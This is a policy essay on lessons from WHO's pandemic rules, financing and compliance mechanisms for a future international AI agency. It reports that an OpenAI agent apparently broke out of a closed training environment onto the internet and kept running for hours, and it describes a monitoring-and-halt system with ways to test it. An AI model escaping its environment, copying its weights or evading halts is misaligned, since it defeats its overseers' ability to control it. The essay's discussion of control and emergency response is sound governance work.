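The panel gave two explanations: governments did not fully grasp the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger remained uncertain. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf add that many officials mistook "PHEIC", the abbreviation for an international health emergency, for bureaucratic jargon.

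Although waiting for better information is often sensible, a government that waits two weeks while cases double every five days faces an outbreak about seven times as large. Countries that acted late still had to impose strict measures, without getting the benefits of early containment.

A clearer name for the alarm would help officials who do not understand it, but would do little to change the minds of those who understand it and still prefer to wait, unless their governments have already decided what actions should follow an alarm.

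### What early-acting countries had ready

Of the 28 countries the panel compared, China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam tried hardest to stop the virus altogether. The successful countries found cases quickly, traced contacts, gave infected people somewhere to isolate and supported those who lost income. Many governments in East and South-East Asia had set up clear chains of command and central health agencies after SARS. Some countries that had been through Ebola reused their coordination structures for COVID-19, although the two diseases are very different.

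South Korea had also changed its law after an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, so that regulators could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. Officials asked companies for a coronavirus test on 27 January 2020 and approved the first one on 4 February, while other governments were still deciding how seriously to take the WHO's emergency declaration.

The panel chose its 28 countries partly to include the lowest, middling and highest death rates, so comparing them can suggest why some did better but cannot prove it. The countries that contained the virus also differed from the rest in geography and in their experience of SARS. Even so, decisions made years earlier plausibly saved those countries time.

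Preparation also helped an organisation outside government. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017 to fund vaccines against a list of likely threats, was sponsoring COVID-19 vaccine candidates by 20 January, ten days before the declaration. It already had money and the authority to spend it, so it could act without waiting for an alarm from WHO.

### Preparedness scores and drills

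Before the pandemic, governments had scored their own readiness in mandatory reports to WHO, and the global average was 64 out of 100. Outside experts had evaluated many countries that volunteered for a Joint External Evaluation, and an academic project, the Global Health Security Index, had published a ranking. According to the panel, none of these measures predicted which countries would respond well to COVID-19.

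The United States ranked first on the index but scored zero for public confidence in its government. The panel thought the measures had paid too little attention to trust, political leadership and the ability to adapt quickly. It is harder to check whether a president will listen to a laboratory's staff than whether the country has a laboratory. Written plans could also give a misleading picture of how prepared a country was. In a 2019 WHO survey, 92 countries reported having a plan for an influenza pandemic, but nearly half of those plans predated the 2009 pandemic or had not been updated since.

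The panel may have been too hard on the scores. Its main chart compares the outside evaluations with the deaths each country reported in the 50 days after its first death. Richer countries usually score higher, but they also detect and report more of their deaths. In 2023 a team that included some of the index's creators used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths instead, and found that countries with better scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The creators had an interest in that result, but their measure of deaths was better. The scores may therefore show how well a country can cope with a long crisis, but not whether its leaders will act in the first month.

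The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, now grades AI companies too. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) has an independent review panel. Such grades can reveal which companies lack a safety policy, but the evidence from health suggests that they will not show which companies would halt a valuable training run at short notice.

The Independent Panel wanted governments to hold yearly exercises involving several ministries and to immediately correct the faults these revealed. Britain's Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic in October 2016, showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020, officials had finished work on only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons.

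Clark and Johnson Sirleaf count 35 exercises worldwide in 2023. If each took place in a different country, they covered about 18% of the 196 states bound by the Regulations. They also praise 7-1-7, a simple standard that several countries use. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the health authorities and seven to respond. A government can fail to meet this standard in a real outbreak, so it tests readiness better than a score for having a plan.

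### The World Bank's automatic trigger

Another way to stop officials from waiting is to take the decision out of their hands. The World Bank tried this with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which began operating in July 2017. Investors bought bonds and related contracts worth $425 million in all. They earned high returns, paid for largely by Japan and Germany, but would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met fixed conditions. For a coronavirus, the main ones were:

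- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- At least 250 people had died.
- At least two countries had each recorded 20 deaths.
- The number of cases was still growing.

COVID-19 met all the conditions on 31 March 2020. The firm responsible for the calculation confirmed this on 17 April, 11 weeks after the declaration, when the world had more than two million confirmed cases. The facility paid out $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

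Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had warned in 2019 that the facility would release money too late because it paid only after people had died. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because so few died in any second country. The Bank had advertised the facility by saying it could have released $100 million in July 2014, during the West African epidemic. The payout conditions suited that epidemic, which killed many people in three neighbouring countries, but not the later one in the Congo.

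The Bank set such strict rules because investors would not have accepted conditions that it could interpret as it liked, and a count of deaths is hard to dispute. The facility also had a smaller cash fund that it could release on expert advice, which was faster than relying on the formula. This fund paid about $60 million towards the Congo's Ebola response.

The Bank did not renew the bonds. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf oppose creating another fund. They want the existing Pandemic Fund, which the Bank has hosted since 2022 to pay for preparedness, to release emergency money as well, through "precautionary and clear triggers". It is hard to design a trigger that responds to early, doubtful evidence and also rests on facts that nobody can contest. One solution is to let doubtful evidence trigger only measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

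### AI measures to agree in advance

AI companies face the same temptation to wait, and they also worry that a rival will overtake them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes how OpenAI slowed down days after Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Either company may have been right about its own models, but without an agreed threshold, each had to decide for itself, knowing that a pause might help its rival.

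Zhang and colleagues describe "frontier safety policies", in which some developers commit in advance to which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, for example, has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. The EU code asks companies to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached. These policies are mainly about prevention, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An international AI agency would also need plans for responding to emergencies when prevention fails.

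Three measures would be useful in many emergencies:

| Measure | Event that could trigger it | Who can order it now |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | A model reaches the internet without permission or tries to copy its weights | The developer; government powers are mostly unclear or untested |
| Withdraw a model | A released model gives reliable help with a biological weapon | The developer; the European Commission, for general-purpose models on the EU market; Chinese regulators, for public services |
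| Alert operators of critical infrastructure | A model is attacking computer systems, or thieves have stolen one that could | Anyone can send a warning, but national cybersecurity agencies have the contacts |

Halting a training run is the best candidate for an automatic rule. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume with little lost work. Suppose an hour's halt wastes $300,000 of computing time and, if the danger is real, prevents $100 million in damage. The threshold formula *C*/(*C* + *L*) then gives 0.3/(0.3 + 100), so the developer should halt the run if the probability of real danger is above about 0.3%. These figures are invented, but the true threshold is probably also low. The trigger should be the event in the developer's logs, not the agency's level of alarm.

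Withdrawing a model is more disruptive because hospitals, banks and other customers may depend on it. The developer could first switch off the dangerous function or return customers to an earlier version. Nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

Warning the operators of power grids and hospitals takes little effort, but only if the agency already knows whom to call and those people know what to do. The agency could write standard messages in advance, including instructions for disconnecting AI agents from important systems.

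The legal powers are patchy. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models date from August 2026 and would be hard to apply to a model still in training. Laws in California and New York mostly require companies to publish safety policies and report incidents. The US government has no law made for this purpose, though it can try to stretch older ones, such as export controls. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes two bills that would create such a law. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to companies. Neither bill had passed by late September. Shortly before then, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch and check regularly that it works.

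OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. For these approaches to serve an agency, each government would have to name an official and give them the legal power to order each measure at any hour.

### Testing OpenAI's 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a closed training environment. According to Stan, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. As in February 2020, a working alarm did not lead to a prompt response.

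OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October. In OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company then described a central system that tracks the jobs in which its researchers run models. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), it works like this:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job.
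2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for computing to produce more output, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not.
4. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until it is working again.

The software temporarily stores permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. The system covers all research on frontier models but not yet all of OpenAI's other research. Public services have separate arrangements.

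This claim is much more useful than a preparedness score of 64 because an outsider with a stopwatch could disprove it. METR or another embedded evaluator could pick a running job at random and, without warning, ask staff to stop it. The evaluator could also switch off Control Room during a test to see whether the models stop, and compare Control Room's list of jobs with electricity or computing records to find any missing jobs.

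Even a perfect result would leave out the slowest part of the response, the decision to intervene, because the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system has made it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI limits this delay by halting the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In February 2020, uncertainty led governments to wait instead.

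If the 30-minute rule and the 35-second halt had both worked on 20 September, the run would have ended within about 43 minutes of the agent's first successful query, instead of after about two hours and 42 minutes. A fast model can still do a lot in 43 minutes, and stopping its output does not recall messages it has sent or stop programs it has started elsewhere. The agency should therefore measure the time from the first sign of trouble until everything connected with the model has stopped running.

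### Practising across borders

A company can test its own halt system, but governments and companies have to practise together to test whether a warning from California would reach a hospital in Brazil.

WHO's Exercise Polaris is a model for rehearsing an AI emergency. In April 2025, more than 15 countries spent two days responding to a fictional virus, using their real emergency structures to share information and coordinate staff. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, the second with foreign government partners. It drew on them to write a January 2025 playbook on how companies and governments should voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. In July 2025, government AI institutes from several countries also tested AI agents together, but they were comparing ways to evaluate models rather than rehearsing an emergency.

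An AI agency's exercise should begin without notice, preferably on a public holiday, since WHO made its first requests to China over New Year. Suppose a developer in one country reports that a model has copied itself to servers in a second country and is attacking hospitals in a third. The organisers would record when each person answered the call, who had the legal power to cut off the servers, and whether the hospitals understood the warning. They would then publish the faults, name someone to correct each one by a fixed date, and repeat the parts of the exercise that went wrong.

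## Getting states and companies to comply

The two main reviews of COVID-19 disagreed about why the Regulations had worked so badly. The Independent Panel blamed the text, which it thought hindered quick action more than it helped. The Review Committee found most of the text sound. WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), a summary by an international federation of public health associations, reports the committee's explanation that many governments had applied the Regulations only in part, knew too little about their duties or chose to ignore them, and that WHO had not made full use of its powers.

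If the panel was right, the drafter of an AI agency's rules should write stronger duties. If the committee was right, stronger duties will achieve little until governments have a reason to obey them. The failures in health support each review in part:

| What went wrong | What the rules required | Which review this supports |
|---|---|---|
| WHO made an ordinary request to China two days before it asked for verification | WHO could have asked for verification at once | Review Committee |
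| More than a quarter of national focal points usually notified WHO late | Notification within 24 hours of the assessment | Review Committee |
| WHO's experts waited almost three weeks to visit Wuhan | Nothing, so China could choose the date | Independent Panel |
| Most governments did little in February 2020 | Nothing, because WHO's advice was not binding | Independent Panel |
| Most governments did not promptly explain their travel bans to WHO | An explanation within 48 hours | Both |

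Better wording would not have prevented the late notifications, but WHO's experts would not have got into Wuhan any sooner if compliance had been better. The travel bans are the most instructive case because they involved both problems. Governments broke a clear rule, which fits the committee's diagnosis, but the text was also defective because it attached no consequence to breaking that rule.

### Why the Regulations have "no teeth"

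Critics often complain that the Regulations have "no teeth". Governments grade their own capacities, and they can decline a visit from outside evaluators. Nobody routinely checks whether they meet most of their other duties, such as assessing events promptly. WHO would struggle to do this with so few staff. According to WFPHA, WHO had the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff for all its work under the Regulations in early 2021, fewer than some national public health institutes have.

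A government that breaks the rules faces no fine. If another government complains, the two can negotiate, ask the Director-General to help or go to arbitration, but both must agree to arbitration, and no government is known to have used it. The governments with the best grounds for complaint may also be reluctant to complain because they expect to close their own borders in the next outbreak.

WHO's constitution contains one penalty. The World Health Assembly can suspend the voting rights and services of a member that fails to pay its dues, or "in other exceptional circumstances". It suspended South Africa's vote in 1964 over apartheid, but it does not appear to have punished a member for breaching the Regulations. Suspending services would be a particularly bad punishment, because cutting off help to a country with an outbreak endangers its neighbours.

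### Travel bans and the duty to explain them

Governments have long had a bargain about outbreaks, which *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* calls the "classical regime". A country that reports an outbreak early can expect others to limit the damage to its travel and trade. Article 43 of the Regulations is supposed to protect the reporting country's side of this bargain. It works as follows:

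1. A government may go further than WHO advises. It must have scientific grounds, and no less restrictive measure that is reasonably available may offer the same protection.
2. If it turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must inform WHO and give its health reasons within 48 hours.
3. WHO shares those reasons with other governments and may ask the government to reconsider.
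4. A country that the measure affects may ask for talks.
5. The government must review the measure within three months.

On 7 February 2020, WHO knew of 72 member states that had restricted travel because of the new coronavirus. Only 23 (32%) had officially reported their restrictions to WHO, which learned of the other 49 from the media or public announcements. The share that properly justified their restrictions was probably lower still, because a government can report a restriction without giving good reasons for it. Forman and Habibi, in *Towards Reimagining IHR Article 43 Travel Restrictions*, found that governments often failed to justify their restrictions adequately and almost universally departed from WHO's advice.

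States also moved faster than WHO. By the time Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, 60% of WHO's members had adopted some kind of travel measure, according to *The adoption of international travel measures*. Many had only begun screening passengers for symptoms, which does not usually interfere much with travel, so the 60% figure does not measure how many had broken the rules. But about half of all members later closed their borders completely at some point in the pandemic's first year.

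Stocking's panel had found that nearly a quarter of member states went beyond WHO's travel advice during the earlier Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* describes reactions ranging from complete adoption to complete disregard, including general travel bans. Governments that ignored the advice in 2014 faced no consequences, so governments in 2020 had little reason to fear any.

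Dias Simoes (2022) argues that more precise rules on travel measures would have a stronger "compliance pull", even if they were not binding. Article 43 partly supports this. Its test of "reasonably available alternatives" is so vague that a government can defend almost any ban, and *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19* reports that lawyers are considerably divided on which bans it permits. A more precise test would help. But the 48-hour deadline for reporting restrictions is already precise, and two-thirds of the governments with restrictions had not reported them. Precise rules make breaches easier to see, but someone still has to monitor compliance and respond to breaches.

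It is also unclear whether governments were wrong to restrict travel. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* condemns the bans as reflexive, discriminatory and sometimes made for domestic political reasons. Many surely were, but New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept deaths very low, and Forman and Habibi describe mixed evidence on whether such restrictions worked. WHO itself first opposed travel restrictions, then recommended that governments weigh the risks. A rule requiring every government to follow WHO's first advice would have made some countries less safe.

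The duty to give reasons is easier to defend than a duty to follow advice because it lets a government act first. WHO would also have learned from those reasons, in early February, which governments had evidence and which were copying their neighbours. The 2024 amendments did little to strengthen this part of the Regulations.

WHO can at least name governments that break the rules. WHO's *Additional health measures in relation to the COVID-19 outbreak, 2 August 2023* (2023) lists eight that still required travellers to be vaccinated, contrary to the Regulations. Six were Pacific island states, such as Tuvalu and Nauru, and the others were Liberia and Equatorial Guinea. Island states with few hospital beds had more reason than most to be cautious. By then, three months after the emergency ended, the larger offenders of 2020 had mostly dropped their restrictions.

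### What happened to southern Africa after Omicron

On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus to WHO, about two weeks after doctors took the first known sample. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 29 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight southern African countries.

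South Africa's foreign ministry likened the bans to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing, and WHO also criticised them. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain and the United States had imposed bans on the countries that announced the variant, but neither extended its ban to the Netherlands. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December because Omicron was by then spreading widely at home.

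South African scientists kept reporting, and in 2022 they announced two more Omicron subvariants. But a finance minister elsewhere who saw countries ban travel from southern Africa after South Africa reported Omicron in November 2021 would have concluded that reporting can hurt a country's economy.

A rough calculation shows how a drafter can change that lesson. Let *B* be the loss from bans once the world learns of an outbreak, and *H* the value of the help a country gets for reporting. Let *q* be the probability that outsiders discover an outbreak the government tries to hide, and *P* the penalty for hiding it. A government that reports ends up with *H* − *B*. One that hides the outbreak can expect −*q*(*B* + *P*). Reporting is the better choice when

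*H* − *B* > −*q*(*B* + *P*), which rearranges to ***H* + *qP* > (1 − *q*)*B***.

WHO has no penalty for concealment, so if it also offers no help, a government never gains financially by reporting. Many report anyway because they want to save lives or protect their reputations, but a drafter should not depend on this.

Suppose a country would lose $2 billion by reporting an outbreak, roughly the estimated cost of the 1994 plague panic to India. With a 50% chance of discovery and no help, the penalty for hiding the outbreak would have to exceed $2 billion to make reporting the better choice. Help worth $500 million would lower that to $1 billion. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would lower it to about $220 million, even with no help. Better detection can therefore greatly reduce the penalty needed, which matters because governments rarely agree to heavy penalties for themselves.

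The drafter can also reduce *B*. After Ebola, Stocking's panel suggested looking at insurance for countries that lose trade because they report outbreaks. An AI developer that reports a fault could likewise lose customers to rivals whose models have the same fault. The agency's rules could require any government that bans a model after a report to give its reasons within 48 hours and to treat other models with the same fault the same way. They could also let the ban lapse if the government gives no reasons.

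### Peer review and the committee created in 2024

The Review Committee wanted compulsory, periodic reviews of each country's capacities, like those of the UN Human Rights Council, in which governments question one another about their records. WHO began voluntary trials of such reviews in 2021, starting with the Central African Republic.

Governments have usually attended their human rights reviews. Every UN member took part in the first round, although Israel missed its original date in 2013. The United States did not attend its own review in November 2025. The reviews are less effective at changing what governments do, because allies can use their time to praise each other and the government under review decides which recommendations to accept.

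The 2024 amendments created a committee of all member states to help carry out the Regulations. It must meet at least once every two years. The committee is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and cannot punish anyone. The new National IHR Authority in each country should make it easier to find out who was responsible for a failure, but the committee can do little in response to the failure.

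This design suits governments that want to comply but lack laboratories or trained staff, and does nothing about those that have these resources and prefer to withhold information. An AI agency would face the second problem more often, because frontier developers and their home governments have plenty of money and expertise.

### Trading flu samples for vaccines

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories. An Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia expected to be unable to afford it. Indonesia was unwilling to keep supplying the samples for free. The refusal worried other countries, which needed the samples to track the virus.

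After four years of talks, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It sets up an exchange:

1. Countries send samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic to laboratories in a network that WHO coordinates.
2. The laboratories study the samples and prepare viruses from which companies can make vaccines.
3. A vaccine maker that wants this material signs a contract with WHO. It must choose at least two commitments from a list. It may promise, for example, to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, or to reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price.
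4. Companies that use the network also pay towards its costs, about $28 million a year in total.

WHO has signed contracts with most of the large flu vaccine makers. These contracts bind companies directly, which the Regulations cannot do. Companies also make their commitments before a pandemic, when they don't yet know how much their vaccines will be worth or which governments will demand them.

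Nobody has had to keep these promises yet, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. When one comes, countries may block exports from the factories they host, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in spring 2021. The contracts also bind only companies that need physical samples. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a genome posted online, so it would not have had to sign one under a framework like the one for flu.

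### The unfinished annex on pathogens

The Pandemic Agreement is meant to extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating companies would give WHO access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, and would donate at least half of that share. The treaty cannot open for signature until governments adopt the annex that sets out the details.

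The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). In July, the Africa Group and the European Union presented rival models. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing databases of genetic sequences and legally binding contracts. The models differ on where samples and data should be held, under what conditions laboratories may share them, and when a company starts to owe something in return.

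Negotiators disagree over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only list minimum requirements, leaving WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later. Developing countries fear that with only minimum requirements, they would hand over samples and then find the companies' promises too weak to enforce. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round raised the issue of contracts. It is also reasonable to fear that if the terms are too strict, companies may stay out and work from sequences they can get elsewhere.

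Observers disagreed about how badly the talks were going. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Ramakrishnan, who writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, found the September talks calm and saw positions converging (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). But negotiators were still discussing substantive questions, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom an advisory group should report.

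Another round was due from 2 to 13 November. The annex was still unfinished in early December 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the target. Buder had reported in July that negotiators thought it was unlikely to be finished earlier.

Governments postponed the exchange because it was the hardest part of the treaty, and this has delayed the rest. Drafters of an AI agreement should expect similar trouble over who gets access to frontier models, and should try to put at least a simple version of that exchange in the main text.

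### The United States leaves WHO

The US withdrawal from WHO in January 2026 shows the limit of any penalty. A government that can leave will accept a penalty only if leaving would be worse, so *P* in the formula above cannot exceed the value of membership to that government. For the United States under President Trump, that value was apparently negative. Its departure also deprived WHO of its largest government donor.

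The United States lost little by leaving WHO, partly because WHO cannot keep most of its benefits from outsiders. American scientists can still read its outbreak bulletins. If WHO controls an epidemic abroad, Americans are safer whether or not their government helped pay for the work. WHO would be foolish to withhold a warning from a country of more than 300 million people as punishment.

A drafter can therefore either give members something valuable that outsiders do not get, or have the penalty imposed by someone the offender still has to deal with after leaving, such as a customer or a bank.

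### Airlines, banks and ozone

Aviation does the second of these well. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run compulsory audits of how well governments supervise their airlines. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but governments can keep foreign airlines out of their airspace. ICAO announced a serious safety concern about Thailand in 2015, and later that year the US regulator downgraded the country's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand overhauled its supervision. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until April 2025.

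Audits are better at detecting a weak regulator than one that trusts its companies too much. The United States had scored well in its ICAO audit, yet its regulator had left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators could easily come to trust companies too much as well, because a few large companies know far more than the officials who supervise them.

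The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts pressure on governments through banks and investors. Its standards are not legally binding, but experts from other countries evaluate each government. Governments with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" until they correct them, which makes banks and investors more cautious. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. WHO has no penalty close to that size.

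But the task force lists mostly poorer countries, and governments may pass laws mainly to get off the list. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put Russia on either of its lists, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Such lists can be unfair because governments decide who goes on them, and powerful governments protect themselves and sometimes each other.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses both payments and trade restrictions to get countries to comply. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Since 1991, richer members have paid into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, other members offered money to close its factories while restricting its exports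 of the chemicals. Russia stopped making them in 2000.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls fell by about 99%. The treaty had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a developer that gives up a dangerous model has no equally profitable substitute to sell. Scientists can also detect violations of the treaty by sampling the air, but air samples can't reveal that a developer has secretly trained a model. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. Other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly.

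### What could bind the countries and companies that build frontier AI

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for AI from five security arrangements: the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. They compared the arrangements' powers and governance and examined cases of non-compliance. Their lessons include the need for strong verification, incentives to join and effective enforcement.

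The clearest warning is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. By contrast, the nuclear system offered countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections, and its inspectors' findings could lead to UN Security Council sanctions.

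An AI agency could try to use four kinds of access in a similar way:

| What the agency could make conditional | Who controls it | Whom it could influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others | Countries and companies that cannot make their own | It does not restrain the United States |
| Markets | The European Union and other large markets | Companies that want to sell there | It has little hold on models that companies use only internally |
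| Frontier models | Developers and their home governments | Countries without a frontier developer | Countries with their own models do not need it |
| Safety research and warnings | Developers, institutes and the agency | Anyone with the same safety problem | Withholding them makes everyone less safe |

Chips look like the strongest of these because so few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Suppliers could sell only to data centres that admit the agency's inspectors. But chips already delivered would keep working, and the threat of cutting off supply gets weaker as more countries learn to make their own. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China has responded by investing heavily in its own chip industry.

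The European Union can make reporting a condition of market access without American or Chinese consent, much as a country can refuse to let an unsafe airline land. But companies may stay away. In 2024, Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing the bloc's unpredictable rules. A single medium-sized country would have even less influence, so several would have to set the same condition.

Access to models is the closest equivalent to the vaccines in the flu framework. Countries that report incidents and admit inspectors could get early access to frontier models to find weaknesses in the software their hospitals and banks use. Early access would be valuable to most countries, but not to the United States or China.

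The agency should not make safety warnings conditional on compliance. If it knows how thieves stole one company's model weights, it needs to warn every developer, including those that break its rules. It can reserve other benefits, such as seats on its technical committees or a share of its computing power for safety research, for those that comply.

Companies could sign contracts with the agency, modelled on the flu framework. A developer would promise in advance to report listed incidents, preserve its logs and admit evaluators. In return, it would get the agency's help in an emergency and certification that chip suppliers and large customers would recognise. Because the company itself would sign, its government would not need to pass a new law, though a hostile government could forbid it to hand over information.

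The contract would also need a penalty large enough to deter developers from hiding incidents. Suppose a developer expects to lose $500 million by reporting an escaped model, gets no help, and sees a 20% chance that anyone will find out if it stays quiet. By the formula above, the penalty must exceed $2 billion. Existing fines would be too small for a company with sales of $50 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the penalty would only need to exceed $500 million, a third of the EU's maximum. The loss and the odds are invented, but they suggest that California's limit is far too low for a large developer.

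Contracts and fines would not secure compliance from the American and Chinese governments, because each can protect its own developers and neither needs the agency's models or money. But each wants to know what the other is doing. The START treaties relied on the same interest. Under New START, the last of them, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. A country that refused inspectors could expect to lose its own right to inspect.

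That penalty needs no court, but it protects the agreement only while both sides want the information. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 after a break for COVID-19, and suspended the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States then stopped sharing some of its own data. An agreement could limit the damage from a similar quarrel over AI by keeping incident warnings separate from inspections, so that a government that turns inspectors away still has to warn the other side about an escaped model.

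## Paying for the agency and keeping it independent and answerable

An international AI agency would have to inspect rich companies and sometimes embarrass the governments that pay for it. WHO's members have often weakened it, without breaking any rule, by choosing what to fund. But an agency that answers to nobody is also dangerous. Journalists, not WHO's own controls, uncovered the worst recent misconduct there.

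### Membership fees and earmarked gifts

WHO is funded mainly by assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are membership fees that governments must pay, based largely on the size of each country's economy. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations and others, who usually earmark them for a particular disease, country or project. In 2020–2021, when the two main COVID-19 reviews were under way, membership fees covered about 16% of WHO's two-year budget of $5.8 billion and about a quarter of its base budget, which excludes polio eradication and emergency appeals.

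Because of earmarking, a WHO manager can have millions for polio but no money to pay someone who assesses outbreak reports. Malay Mail (2024) reported that in 2023 the emergencies programme was $411 million short, about a third of its budget, while WHO as a whole was "relatively well funded". According to WHO's *Status of implementation of the recommendations* (2024), 930 of the programme's 2,716 planned posts were vacant in March 2023, mainly for lack of money. The staff shortage made it harder to give governments timely scientific advice.

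Donors also lose interest between emergencies. WHO cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half for 2014–2015, and Guinea reported Ebola in the third month of that period.

The Review Committee on COVID-19 put the staff cost of WHO's work under the Regulations at $42 million for about 194 full-time posts, or roughly $216,000 a post. That estimate excludes travel, laboratories and computer systems, and for staff who also do other work, it depends on how managers divide up those people's time. The emergencies programme alone had 1,786 core staff in March 2023, and much of what they do would count under a broader definition of work under the Regulations. An AI agency should work out the cost of each duty separately, so that governments can see what they are paying for when they add one.

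### WHO's budget without the United States

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response considered WHO's finances a major risk to its integrity and independence. The panel wanted fees to cover two thirds of the base budget, an organised fundraising round to cover the rest, and none of the money to be earmarked.

In 2022 governments agreed to a more modest plan to raise fees in steps to half of the base budget by 2030–2031. The target is based on the 2022–2023 budget, so it will not grow with inflation or new duties.

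Governments then approved two 20% increases in fees, but the United States, whose share was 22%, left. WHO's draft calculations for 2026 used a "78% model", which in effect removed the American share instead of charging it to the other members. The fees due are therefore only about 12% higher than in 2020–2021 (1.2 × 1.2 × 0.78 ≈ 1.12).

WHO had meanwhile cut its planned base budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Devex's *WHO grapples with deepening funding shortfall* put expected fees at just over $1 billion, only about a quarter of the reduced budget. Governments would have to pay $2.8 billion in fees to reach the panel's two thirds.

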